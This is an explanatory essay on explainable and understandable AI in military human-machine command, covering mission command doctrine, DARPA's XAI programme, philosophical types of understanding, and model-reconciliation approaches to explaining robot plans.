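# Explainable and Understandable AI in Human-Machine Command

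## Command, explanation and the machine as subordinate

Explainable AI (xAI) is a set of methods by which an AI system gives reasons for its outputs or otherwise describes how it behaves. Understandable AI (uAI), which Hussein Abbass and colleagues proposed in a 2024 editorial, also requires that the receiver of the explanation, whether a person or another machine, get the evidence needed to understand the system and be able to use that evidence. A system can therefore be explainable without being understandable, because it can give a correct explanation that the receiver cannot follow.

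Military command is a hard case for both explainable and understandable AI. An officer who gives a subordinate a task often cannot watch the work but is still responsible for the result. Armies have spent some two centuries working out what officers and subordinates need to know about each other for this to go well, and the subordinate may now be a machine. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most military robots are still remotely controlled, but that advances in AI are opening up roles that only soldiers used to fill.

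### Command and control

Soldiers tend to say "command and control" together, though the two words mean different things. Command is the lawful authority that an officer holds over subordinates through rank or appointment. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the source of most of the definitions below, gives it four elements: authority, responsibility, decision making and leadership. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024), which Hepworth and colleagues quote at length, adds accountability and distinguishes what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (decides and leads).

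Control is the regulation of forces as they carry out the decision. Staff officers collect reports, pass on information and coordinate units. The US Army regards command as more art than science and control as more science than art, because much of control concerns things a staff can measure.

Command also belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters, and that individual can delegate authority to a subordinate but not responsibility. If a lieutenant uses delegated authority badly, the lieutenant must account for it to the captain, and the captain must still answer for it to superiors. If a machine takes the lieutenant's place, the captain remains just as responsible, but the lieutenant's duty to account to the captain has no obvious equivalent.

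### Mission command

Under mission command (in German *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics"), the superior states an operation's purpose, limits and end state, and the subordinate decides how to get there. The idea goes back to Prussian reformers who began to rethink command after Napoleon beat their army at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan was certain past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that a commander who kept intervening took on work that belonged to others. NATO has since adopted mission command as its command philosophy. The UK Ministry of Defence (2022) describes it as based on commanders stating their intent clearly and giving their subordinates freedom.

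Mission command has been less consistent in practice than in doctrine. The Australian Army Research Centre reports David Stahel's argument that *Auftragstaktik* never had a golden age, because German commanders understood it differently where they adopted it at all. The US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* quotes General Townsend as conceding that many in the service found the idea "confusing or insincere". The Australian Defence Force's current doctrine has moved from mission command as a single concept towards a spectrum of ways to command.

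For example, suppose a woman needs to sell her car by the 30th to pay the deposit on a flat. She is about to spend a month abroad, so she asks her brother to sell it. If she tells him only to "get £6,000 for it", he will turn down £5,800 on the 29th, and she will miss the deposit. If she tells him instead that she needs the money by the 30th, that she would rather take a bit less than be late, and that nobody may drive the car away before paying, he can deal with buyers she didn't anticipate.

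In military language, she has given him her commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. The Australian definition includes the method, but the American one does not. The US Army wants soldiers two levels below the commander to be able to remember the statement, and advises that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long.

When the brother accepts £5,800 on the 29th, he shows disciplined initiative, which is independent action within the commander's intent. For American soldiers this is a duty. The subordinate follows the order until it no longer fits the situation, then acts to achieve what the commander wanted and reports as soon as possible. He should ask first if there is time. Otherwise, he weighs the gain against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and considers whether the action would further the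 higher commander's intent. If he is still unsure whether to call or act, the US Army wants him to act, provided he can stay within the intent.

Before she leaves, the sister should ask him to repeat her instructions. He says, "Money in the bank by the 30th, I can go down to £5,000, no keys until they've paid." She had £5,500 in mind, and she finds out now instead of in a month. This is a back brief, in which the subordinate restates the order and the plan so that the commander can check that the order was clear. American practice often splits it into two briefs. In a confirmation brief, straight after the order, the subordinate repeats what the commander wants and why. In a later back brief, he explains how he plans to do it. The commander in Marine Corps University's training page *8-23 Brief Purpose* values the confirmation brief because it exposes gaps in the plan and discrepancies between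 his own plan and those of his subordinates. Chief Executive's article *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me* recommends these techniques to business managers for the reason given in its title.

### Why delegation needs understanding in both directions

The US Army argues for delegating decisions because no plan can cover everything that might happen in a battle, and no one person can keep up with every decision. The enemy may do something unusual, a road may turn out to be impassable, or units may use up their supplies faster than expected. The subordinate on the spot often sees the situation better than headquarters does, but he can act on what he sees only if he knows the purpose of his order. When the situation changes in ways the order's wording doesn't cover, he has to rely on that purpose to decide what to do.

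The manual's illustration is an exchange of letters from the American Civil War. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant asked William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, push into the enemy's interior and damage its resources for war. Grant declined to set a plan of campaign and asked only that Sherman send his own as early as he could. Sherman replied with a plan on 10 April. He also said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general, an aim Grant had not mentioned in the passage the US Army prints. Sherman had worked out how his task served the larger campaign, and his reply was better evidence of understanding than an accurate repetition of the order would have been.

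Grant needed to understand Sherman too. A commander who delegates takes responsibility for decisions he will not see, so he has to know roughly what sort of decisions to expect. The US Army therefore tells commanders to delegate on the basis of a subordinate's capabilities and experience. The sister with the car does the same if she knows her brother, setting a floor price if he hates haggling or a deadline if he will hold out to the last day for another £50.

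Mutual understanding, in this sense, means that commander and subordinate each have an adequate grasp of the task, its purpose and what the other will do. The US Army accepts that each level of command will have a slightly different picture, and it prioritizes agreement on the outcome over agreement on the method. Mutual understanding also comes in degrees, and the Army lists it among the factors to consider when deciding how tightly to control a subordinate, along with trust, training, risk and legal or ethical ambiguity. When understanding is limited, a commander can compensate with narrower orders, though these reduce the freedom that made delegation worthwhile.

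Among people, this understanding comes from common schooling, a professional language, training together and frequent frank talk, and it fades if they stop communicating. Even with all of these, it can fail. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, the US Army officer Lawrence Shattuck examined how commanders passed on their intent in four active-duty combat battalions and called the findings "sobering".

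### What explainable AI set out to do

A machine has none of that shared background, and even specialists may not understand how it works. Early AI programs reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print them as an explanation, but the printout often did little to help users understand. Modern systems learn their own internal representations from data. Deep neural networks in particular perform very well but are very hard to interpret.

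The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, treated explainability as a problem for soldiers and analysts. It formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, says the aim is for end users to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. The programme's web page, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes these users as future "warfighters" and the systems as their "machine partners".

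In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, published in 2019, midway through the work, Gunning and Aha give the agency's definition of an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The last requirement goes well beyond justifying a single output, and is close to what a commander wants to know about a subordinate before letting him act unsupervised.

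The programme asked its researchers three questions: how to build learned models that are easier to explain, how to design the interface that presents explanations to users, and what makes an explanation work psychologically. Eleven teams worked on the first two, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the third. Gunning and Aha also ruled out any purely automatic score for explanations. They considered an explanation effective if it helped the user, which had to be tested through experiments with people.

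"Explanation" can mean several different things. A system might label a photograph "cat" with a probability of 0.93 and give no explanation. An explanation by features lists what counted towards the answer, such as fur, whiskers and claws, and may mark the relevant part of the picture. Developers can estimate which features counted without looking inside the system, by altering the input piece by piece and observing how the output changes. An explanation by example shows the new photograph beside similar ones from the training data, and the user judges how alike they are.

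Stated reasons take the form of a sentence or a short narrative. Charles River Analytics, which led one of DARPA's teams, produced them by experiment. The researchers included or removed concepts that a user would recognise, recorded how the system's behaviour changed, built a causal model from the results and turned that model into a narrative. Gunning and Aha mention a less laborious option, which is to train a second network to write explanations without explicitly identifying the features that the first one used. A user could find such an explanation plausible and still be wrong about what the system had done.

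Gunning and Aha give a military example in which an operator sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to understand how it makes decisions in order to use it properly on later missions. Their list of questions for such a user is much like what a captain might ask a new lieutenant. The user would want to know why the vehicle did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

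However, the person asks all six questions, and all six are about the machine. None tests whether the machine has registered what the person wanted, which is the purpose of a back brief. The closest thing in the programme was a plan by the team at the University of California, Berkeley, to use a model of the user's beliefs to select explanations. That would improve the explanations, but it would not check whether the machine had registered an order correctly.

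### The machine as subordinate

Hepworth and colleagues address the military and technical problems together. They want increasingly autonomous robots to work under a commander's intent instead of constant supervision, which they call meaningful human command. Their premise, stated in a footnote, is that effective command "requires a level of mutual understanding" and that AI complicates this. They refer readers to the 2024 editorial for the gap between explainable and understandable AI. In the main text, they describe shared understanding as "an open research challenge" in cognitively heterogeneous teams, whose members represent, reason about and communicate the situation in different ways, as people and machines do. They argue that meeting this challenge requires transparency and explanation in both directions.

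They also judged whether each of the main principles of mission command could apply to a machine, revising an assessment that R. J. Bunker published in 2020 through the Association of the United States Army.

Both assessments hold that a machine can accept risk but cannot take part in mutual trust, because a commander can gain confidence in a machine but the machine does not trust the commander. Bunker answered "yes and no" on the other four principles: orders, intent, initiative and shared understanding. The 2026 revision answers yes on all four, though it keeps the machine's initiative within set bounds and counts shared understanding only as "functional confidence".

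That rating for shared understanding is hard to accept at face value. Hepworth and colleagues grant that a machine will not understand as a person does, but credit it with a functional model of the mission, objectives, constraints and intent. They raised the rating after working through a fictional casualty evacuation and reviewing recent advances in AI. No field trial of such a machine supports it, and the "yes" is hard to reconcile with their own description of the problem as open. They are more cautious in their notes on future research, where they write that studies of shared understanding between people and robots have measured only the human side, and that the field has yet to define understanding in the machine, let alone measure it.

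The robot vehicle in the scenario gives a back brief, confirming its mission, its route and the main constraints. That would catch a misheard instruction. But a machine could put together the same reply from the wording of the order and the route already chosen, so the commander would learn much less from a correct back brief than Grant learned from Sherman's letter.

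## What separates explainable from understandable AI

In *From explainable artificial intelligence (xAI) to understandable artificial intelligence (uAI)*, Abbass, Crockett and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should judge an AI system by whether its user comes to understand it. Similarly, a captain who wants to know whether a lieutenant has grasped an order asks the lieutenant, because rereading the order would only show how good the order was. They propose understandable AI as a correction to research on explainable AI. In their view, researchers began with explanation as a means of helping people understand AI systems, but much of the field came to treat the explanation itself as the goal.

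They are right about the original aim. DARPA's programme shared it, and Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, report broad agreement that people explain things in order to be understood. They add that researchers know little about what understanding is, what forms it takes or how to measure it. This may partly explain why the field drifted, since a research group can build and publish an explanation method without settling any of those questions. But the criticism doesn't apply to everyone. DARPA's programme at least considered the people receiving explanations, through its user experiments, and a five-page editorial has little room to document a trend across a field.

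The editorial grew out of a debate at an IEEE congress in 2024, where the affirmative side argued that xAI is necessary for trust, safety and accountability. A user who cannot find out why a system acts as it does has poor grounds for relying on it or overriding it. An engineer cannot be sure of having fixed a failure without knowing why it happened, and an officer who is accountable for a machine's actions needs to be able to explain them.

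Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues defend a narrower version in *Explaining Explaining*. People happily use satellite navigation and search engines without any explanation, they point out, and a doctor can use an unexplained X-ray program as an aid if she knows how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. They object to unexplained systems based on machine learning when these operate autonomously in a critical domain, as a robot vehicle that evacuates casualties would. Regulators have been less strict, and Nirenburg and colleagues complain that they keep approving systems whose operation nobody can explain. By June 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 343 medical devices that used AI or machine learning.

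Someone could accept the whole case for xAI and still side with Abbass and colleagues. Accountability could require an explanation that nobody needed for understanding, since investigators of a death may want a statement of reasons on file even if the commander understood the machine. But an explanation that nobody can follow does little for trust or safety. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on the ethics of people working alongside robot swarms in emergencies, makes shared responsibility depend on someone being able to understand how the swarm behaved. On that view, the argument for xAI leads to uAI, because the understanding that an explanation produces makes someone answerable.

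### Three types of understanding

The philosopher Christoph Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, sorts understanding by the grammar of the sentences people use to claim it. Propositional understanding takes a "that" clause, as in "she understands that the train leaves in an hour". Interrogative understanding takes a question word such as "why", "what" or "how". Objectual understanding takes a noun, as in "she understands global warming". This division is common, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists nearly the same three types.

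Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, provides an example of each. A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable weights. When the network gives a wrong answer, backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculates how much a small change in each weight would have changed the error. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. By the chain rule of calculus, the figure for a first-layer weight is a product, with a factor for every layer the calculation has passed back through.

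Suppose a trainee has a neural network whose first layer hardly learns. If she understands that backpropagation calculates the effect of each weight on the error, her understanding is propositional. If she understands why the first layer hardly learns, it is interrogative. The reason might be that backpropagation multiplies together a small factor from each layer. When ten layers each contribute a factor of a quarter, the product is about one in a million, so the first layer's weights barely change. If she understands backpropagation as a whole, her understanding is objectual. She sees how the number of layers, the kind of layer and the size of each adjustment are related, and can usually predict the effect of changing one of them.

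Propositional understanding, or understanding that something is so, matters little here. Baumberger thinks it is the same as knowing that something is so. Gordon (2012), in *Is There Propositional Understanding?*, would drop the notion because she thinks other mental states account for every apparent case of it.

The difference between interrogative and objectual understanding matters much more for machines. Most xAI methods of the kind described earlier explain one output at a time, answering "why" questions such as why the system labelled this photograph "cat" or why the vehicle turned left at this junction. But a commander deciding whether to send a vehicle out alone wants to understand the vehicle itself, and Baumberger lists machines among the things that people understand objectually.

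A system could explain every one of its outputs correctly and its operator might still not understand it as a whole, if Baumberger is right that understanding also requires some awareness of how the explanations fit together. For example, an operator could have a correct explanation for each of a hundred decisions a vehicle has made and still be unable to say how it will behave in a new situation. Baumberger is disagreeing with the philosopher Kareem Khalifa, who has suggested that understanding a subject is just understanding why some significant set of facts about it hold.

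### Why an explanation is not enough

Abbass and colleagues hold that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. These are two claims, and they need separate arguments.

The claim that explanation is not sufficient for understanding rests on two premises. The first is that understanding why something happened takes more than a correct statement of its cause. The second is that a person can receive and believe such a statement without gaining the rest of what understanding requires. Baumberger supports both with an example. A reliable climate scientist tells you that the world has warmed mainly because of greenhouse gases. You now know why it has warmed. But you don't understand why if you have no idea how greenhouse gases could warm anything and you believe the explanation only because an expert gave it to you.

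According to Baumberger, understanding requires a set of abilities that having an explanation doesn't guarantee. Someone who understands why an outcome occurred can, to some extent, follow and give an explanation that shows how the outcome depends on its cause. They can also infer the outcome from the cause, both in this case and in similar cases that haven't occurred. Suppose an instructor tells the trainee that the first layer of her network hardly learns "because the factors are small". She has an explanation, but she doesn't understand the problem if she can't say whether a two-layer network would have it too, or what would happen if every factor were one.

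Other philosophers tie explanation and understanding more closely. Peter Lipton wrote in 2004 that understanding is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". On this view, the trainee only needs to be told more, including how the result depends on the number of layers and what happens when the factors change. Baumberger replies that she could know all of this and still be unable to apply it to a network she hadn't seen before. His reply is persuasive, but even if Lipton were right, an explanation would not be enough for understanding, because Lipton requires the receiver to know the cause, and an explanation in notation she can't read doesn't give her that knowledge. Buschmeier and colleagues, who mostly stay out of this dispute, also accept that an explanation of any quality may produce no understanding, or a false impression of it.

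An explanation can also fail because it is wrong, so understanding it doesn't guarantee understanding the thing it explains. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Baumberger points out that a person can understand phlogiston theory very well but cannot use it to understand burning.

Nirenburg and colleagues accuse xAI researchers of falling into this gap by redefining "explanation" to include rationales that an algorithm composes after the event and that need not be the system's actual reasons. They worry about false explanations that the receiver can follow, whereas Abbass and colleagues' 2024 editorial is about explanations that the receiver doesn't understand. A false explanation that is easy to follow is probably more dangerous in command, since an officer who can't follow an explanation at least knows it. Baumberger warns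 that an "aha" feeling doesn't prove that you understand.

According to Baumberger, an explanation doesn't have to be entirely true to help people understand. Physicists explain how real gases behave with the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles are perfect spheres that take up no room and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but under the right conditions the difference between real and ideal gases is negligible, and the law still helps people understand. Buschmeier and colleagues likewise cite the philosopher Andrés Páez's point that understanding is not always factual.

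Suppose a vehicle's explanation is that it keeps ten metres away from people, when the real distance varies between nine and eleven with its speed. This idealisation is good enough for most purposes if the operator knows it is approximate. But if the explanation is that the vehicle stopped for a pedestrian, when it actually stopped for a shadow, the operator will be wrong about what it does on an empty road in the evening. The complaint about invented rationales applies only to this second explanation.

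So the claim that explanation is not sufficient is secure. It holds whether or not understanding turns out to be a kind of knowledge.

### Whether explanation is necessary

It is harder to show that people can understand without explanation. The argument holds only if some understanding doesn't consist in having an explanation, and if people can acquire it without being given one.

Baumberger takes a possible example of understanding without explanation from the philosopher Victor Gijsbers. Eighteenth-century biology, treated purely as a science of classification, did not explain why animals had the features they had. It grouped them by important similarities, and the groups supported successful predictions, such as whether a newly discovered species would be warm-blooded. This seems to be some understanding of the animal kingdom. An operator could gain similar understanding of a vehicle.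 After a month, she knows that it pauses at standing water, drives straight through long grass and stops at wire fences, and she can plan a route without knowing why it does these things.

The example is open to dispute. Baumberger concludes only that if classification gives some understanding, then understanding without explanation is possible. Khalifa has criticised similar cases proposed by Lipton, who tied understanding to causes in 2004 but later argued that it can come without explanation. A sceptic could say that the operator has useful generalisations about the vehicle but won't understand it until she finds out what makes it hesitate.

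Even if the example succeeds, it covers only objectual understanding. In standard cases of understanding why, Baumberger treats an explanation as the means by which a person understands. Someone with no explanation at all for why the vehicle stopped doesn't understand why it stopped.

But nobody has to give the trainee with the ten-layer network an explanation. She could cut the network to two layers, see the first layer start to learn, add layers back one at a time and work out an explanation herself. Much of the disagreement over whether explanation is necessary comes from using the word both for something one party gives another and for something a person has in mind.

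A further objection is that demonstrations and data might count as explanations too. Nirenburg and colleagues allow explanations to include images, videos, body language and live demonstrations. In their simulation, a drone and a ground vehicle search a flat for a man's lost keys while on-screen panels show what the robots perceive, what is on their agenda and, in English, what they are "thinking". They call these panels explanations. DARPA's researchers similarly counted showing a user comparable pictures from the training data as an explanation. If a demonstration is an explanation, an operator who learned from one did have an explanation.

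This rules out some of the examples that a defender of "not necessary" might use, but not all. Buschmeier and colleagues describe explaining as something an explainer and a receiver do together, and the trainee running her own experiments has no explainer. She still counts as having understood without an explanation, even on their generous definition. One could go further and count any data a person learns from, including the trainee's own results, as an explanation. Explanation would then be necessary, but only in the sense that people need some evidence to understand anything, which Abbass and colleagues never denied.

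A person can therefore understand something without being given an explanation. But to understand why something is so, they must have some explanation in mind. Whether objectual understanding also requires this is still disputed.

The editorial's main argument holds even if every system needs explanations. If explanations are insufficient for understanding, judging a system by them alone is a mistake. The further claim that explanations are not necessary matters in practice, because an engineer with a fixed budget might produce more understanding by letting soldiers drive the vehicle around a training area for an afternoon than by improving its explanations. Under uAI, the engineer can choose either approach, because explanation is one kind of evidence among several and the test is what the receiver can do with that evidence.

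### Understanding as ability

Buschmeier and colleagues divide a receiver's understanding into comprehension, or "knowing that", and enabledness, or "knowing how". Each can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints the song about 99 bottles on a wall, counting down by one each verse. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and repeats certain lines while the count is above zero. Someone with deep comprehension sees how the countdown and the stopping condition work together, and may notice that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Someone with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, while fixing the "1 bottles" mistake takes deep enabledness.

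People can have enabledness without comprehension. Native English speakers use "I am eating" and "I eat" correctly without being able to state the rule, and self-taught programmers often write conditions that work but that they can't justify very well. But Buschmeier and colleagues think such cases are rare in complex tasks. A person can memorise steps, but using a skill flexibly in new circumstances takes some grasp of the concepts behind it, and the deepest enabledness requires some comprehension.

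Buschmeier and colleagues also say that they see at most a marginal difference between understanding and knowledge. This conflicts with Baumberger less than it seems to. Baumberger denies that understanding is the same as knowing facts or causes, because it requires abilities, but Buschmeier and colleagues count many of those abilities as knowledge, under "knowing how". Both would test the trainee by giving her something new to do, and both would expect her success to be a matter of degree. *Explicating objectual understanding* defines understanding in similar terms: a person understands a subject to the degree that she can use a theory of it, the theory fits the facts and she is justified in relying on it.

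Calling a system "understandable" is incomplete without saying who should understand it and what they should be able to do as a result. Suppose a mechanic can describe a vehicle's route-planning software in detail but has never got the vehicle across a stream, while a driver gets it across every time but can't say how the software works. Asking which of them understands the vehicle is not very useful, because the mechanic is the one to consult after an accident and the driver is the one to send on tomorrow's mission. The uAI proposal requires that receivers can use the evidence they get, which favours enabledness, but that requirement alone does not determine what they should be able to use it for.

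### Rival vocabularies

Researchers define the field's main terms inconsistently. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, complain that each new contribution seems to bring its own version of terms such as "explanation" and "interpretation". Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, collected published definitions of explainability, interpretability, transparency and understandability, and found that researchers had defined each of the four, at least once, as how understandable a system is to people.

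If "explainable" means that people understand a system's decisions, then no system can be explainable but not understandable. The problem Abbass and colleagues describe in their 2024 editorial would still exist, since systems would still produce accounts that their users couldn't follow, but there would be no convenient way to state it.

Verhagen and colleagues distinguish the terms by whether they describe what the system does or what the user knows. Transparency means that the system discloses information, and explainability means that it clarifies what it has disclosed. Interpretability and understandability describe what the user knows as a result. Transparency can make an incomprehensible system interpretable, and explainability can then make it understandable.

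Verhagen and colleagues illustrate the difference between interpreting and understanding with a robot in a search-and-rescue team. If the robot only proposes searching the kitchen, its human teammate can interpret the proposal. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, the teammate can understand it. The reason is useful because the teammate can now object that the crew has already brought those two people out. By Baumberger's standard, though, it isn't clear that he understands the robot. Knowing the robot's goal would let him work out whether it would still choose the kitchen if it detected one person there and three upstairs, but he can't learn that goal from the sensor report. Verhagen and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes has to explain its goals and knowledge as well as its actions.

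Other papers arrange the terms differently. *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture* (Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, including Abbass, 2020) makes transparency the overarching concept and places interpretability, explainability and predictability under it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* places transparency and explainability alongside traceability, the capacity to reconstruct and audit what a swarm did. In a *Guest Editorial* (2024), published in the same journal five months before the 2024 editorial, "interpretable" describes a model built under constraints that make it easier to understand, while "explainable AI" usually refers to methods for explaining black-box models.

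| | Transparency | Interpretability | Explainability | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verhagen and colleagues | The system discloses information | The user can interpret what it discloses | The system clarifies what it discloses | The user can understand what it discloses |
| Hepworth and colleagues, 2020 | The overarching concept | Part of transparency | Part of transparency | – |
| *Crisis Governance at the Joints* | People have meaningful access to how the system operates | – | The system gives reasons suited to the situation | – |
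| *Guest Editorial* | – | The model obeys constraints that make it easier to understand | A method explains another, black-box model | – |
| Abbass and colleagues | – | – | The system gives an account of its outputs or behaviour | The receiver gets the evidence and can use it |

Some of these differences are only verbal. It makes no difference to a soldier whether the reason on the screen counts as part of the vehicle's transparency or as a separate property called explainability. Verhagen and colleagues also discuss Rosenfeld and Richardson, who use "explainability" for what Verhagen and colleagues would call understandability, and "interpretability" for what Verhagen and colleagues would call explainability. Swapping the labels would remove most of that disagreement. But the wording can affect what a supplier builds. If an army orders a "transparent" vehicle, a supplier who follows the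 2020 architecture would have to make it explainable and predictable too, while one who follows Verhagen and colleagues could stop at disclosing what the vehicle is doing.

Other differences would remain even if everyone used the same terms. One is the distinction in the *Guest Editorial* between a black-box model explained from outside by a second method and a model that people can follow directly. The second method can be wrong about the black-box model, while a model that people can follow directly leaves less room for that kind of error. Another difference is the role given to predictability. An operator may be able to predict what a vehicle will do without any explanation from it, or may have explanations for all its past actions and still be unable to predict its next one.

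The most consequential difference between explainable and understandable AI is where to look for success. An engineer can check that a system discloses and clarifies information by examining the system. Whether it is understandable, in Abbass and colleagues' sense, also depends on the receiver, so the same vehicle with the same software can be understandable to one platoon but not to another.

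## How an explanation can be fitted to what its receiver knows

If one platoon can understand a vehicle that another can't, whoever designs the vehicle's explanations has to allow for what each platoon already knows. Abbass and colleagues' model of how a receiver comes to understand something has four components: incoming evidence, existing knowledge, knowledge fusion and a confidence-change function. Researchers at Arizona State University had already published a mathematical treatment of part of this problem, which they call model reconciliation, and tested it on people.

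### The four components

Suppose a captain has sent a robot vehicle to a village and sees it turn off the main road. She then receives the message "Route 2 rejected, cost 41." The message is evidence, as a table of data or a demonstration would be, and she has to work out how it bears on what she believes. If she doesn't know which road is Route 2 or what the cost measures, she can't use the message. Evidence can also fail because it is false, or so long that she misses the one line that matters.

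Existing knowledge is what the receiver already believes and how confident she is of it. For example, a captain may be confident that the main road is open because she drove along it last week. New evidence brings some of these beliefs to mind. Problems can arise if the receiver is confident of something false, lacks a concept that the evidence depends on, or knows something relevant but doesn't think of it. The last problem is harder for a sender to guard against because testing the receiver's knowledge beforehand wouldn't reveal it.

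Knowledge fusion combines the evidence with the receiver's existing beliefs. Suppose a better message tells the captain that the main road is closed to vehicles over ten tonnes. She drove along it in a car, so the message and her belief that the road is open can both be true. Once she sees this, she has a more detailed belief, that the road is open to cars and closed to heavy vehicles. Fusion fails when a receiver mistakes compatible information for a contradiction and discards part of it. It also fails when she remembers the message but doesn't connect it to what she already knows, so the same detour will surprise her again tomorrow.

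The confidence-change function computes the receiver's new confidence from her earlier confidence and the result of the fusion. The captain might become less sure that a road she has driven is open to the vehicle, and more sure that the vehicle had a reason for its detour. A fluent message may raise her confidence more than its content justifies, and a stubborn officer may read sound evidence without changing his mind.

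### Where the sun rises

Abbass and colleagues use sunrise as an example. An agent is 0.95 confident that the sun rises in the north-east. It receives a conflicting report, then 10,000 observations, and finds that the report covers cases it had not sampled. The table gives the direction of sunrise by hemisphere and season, excluding the polar regions and the equinoxes.

| | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere |
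|---|---|---|
| Summer | North-east | South-east |
| Winter | South-east | North-east |

Suppose the agent has only observed northern summers, and someone in a southern summer reports that "the sun rises in the south-east". On its own, the report looks like a mistake. If each of the 10,000 observations comes with a date and a place, the agent can work out the sunrise direction for every date and place, including those it never observed, and see that the report was right.

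Fusion accounts for most of the change in this example, and a single number would record it poorly. The agent should now have a confidence of about 0.5 that "the sun rises in the north-east" on a day picked at random, because this is true for about half the year in either hemisphere. It should have a confidence of more than 0.95 that "the sun rises in the north-east in a northern summer". An engineer who logged only confidence in the original belief would conclude that the evidence had confused the agent, when the agent had learned a good deal.

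Abbass and colleagues give no formula for the confidence-change function, so their model doesn't determine how much the first report should have changed the agent's confidence. Suppose the agent uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, and considers such a report nine times as likely if its belief is false as if it is true. Its odds then fall from 19:1 to 19:9, and its confidence from 0.95 to about 0.68. An agent that averaged its own 0.95 with the reporter's 0.05 would end up at 0.5. Both agents would fit the model, but both would treat the report as a rival to the original belief, which is the error that fusion should prevent. An editorial can reasonably leave the function open, but a supplier building the model has to choose one, and no one could tell from the editorial whether the choice was bad.

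According to Abbass and colleagues, the sender needs a model of the receiver, must supply evidence in a form the receiver can use, and needs feedback and continual checks on whether the receiver has understood. A model of the receiver can greatly reduce the evidence needed. A sender who knew that the agent had only seen northern summers could have written, "It is December here, and in December the sun rises in the south-east in both hemispheres," and left out the 10,000 observations. But without feedback, the sender would not know whether the agent had accepted or dismissed that sentence.

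Robotics researchers have proposed similar requirements. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) takes four from Sakai and Nagai. The person must be able to interpret the robot's internal model. The robot must have an adequate model of what determines the person's plans, and the person must have an adequate model of what determines the robot's. The person must also be able to follow the robot's explanation.

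### Explanation as model reconciliation

A planning program works from a model, which describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, effects and conditions that must hold before it can be taken. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

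Earlier planning programs explained their plans using only their own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a "soliloquy". It may help an expert who is debugging the program, but most people judge a plan by a different model from the one that produced it. The paper therefore uses two models, the machine's (R) and the human's (H). H is the person's picture of the machine's planning problem, including her map, what she thinks the machine can do and what she thinks its goal is.

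The machine finds a plan π that is optimal in R. If π is not optimal in H, the person will wonder why the machine didn't do something cheaper. An explanation E is a set of changes to H, and it is complete when

C(π, H + E) = min C(p, H + E)

where C(p, H + E) is the cost of plan p in the human's model after the changes, and the minimum is over all possible plans p. Once the person has made the changes, in other words, she can find no better plan than the machine's. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the approach, makes this condition part of the definition of an explanation. The 2017 definition is looser. It counts any set of changes that narrows the gap, in the human's model, between the cost of the machine's plan and the cost of the best plan.

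Every change must also bring H closer to R. The machine can leave things out, but it can't tell the person anything that its own model contradicts. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without this rule could give explanations that are false according to its own model, and they raise the subject of white lies. The rule only keeps explanations consistent with R, so they will still be false wherever R is wrong about the world.

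### A case with four roads

Suppose the captain's vehicle can reach the village by four routes, and that her map is a week old.

| Route | Minutes in the captain's model | Minutes in the vehicle's model | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge road | 10 | Impassable | The bridge is down |
| Forest road | 14 | 22 | Trees have fallen |
| Ridge track | 16 | 16 | – |
| Farm lane | 25 | 19 | Engineers have cleared it |

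The vehicle takes the ridge track, which is six minutes slower than the bridge road in the captain's model. If the vehicle reports only that the bridge is down, her best route becomes the forest road, and the ridge track still looks two minutes slower. If it reports only the fallen trees, she still prefers the bridge. If it reports both, the ridge track is the fastest route in her model too, so the explanation is complete. It is also the shortest complete explanation possible, because no single change would have been enough. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation.

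The vehicle could instead send every difference between the two models. That would add the news about the farm lane, which doesn't affect the choice. One extra item does little harm, but after an earthquake there might be three hundred. Or the vehicle could report only the differences that concern actions in the plan, but here the message would be empty because the captain and the vehicle already agree about the ridge track.

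The order of the items also matters if the captain may stop reading partway through. Reading about the bridge first cuts the gap in her model from six minutes to two, while reading about the trees first leaves it at six. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes how to order a robot's statements so that the user learns as much as possible from them.

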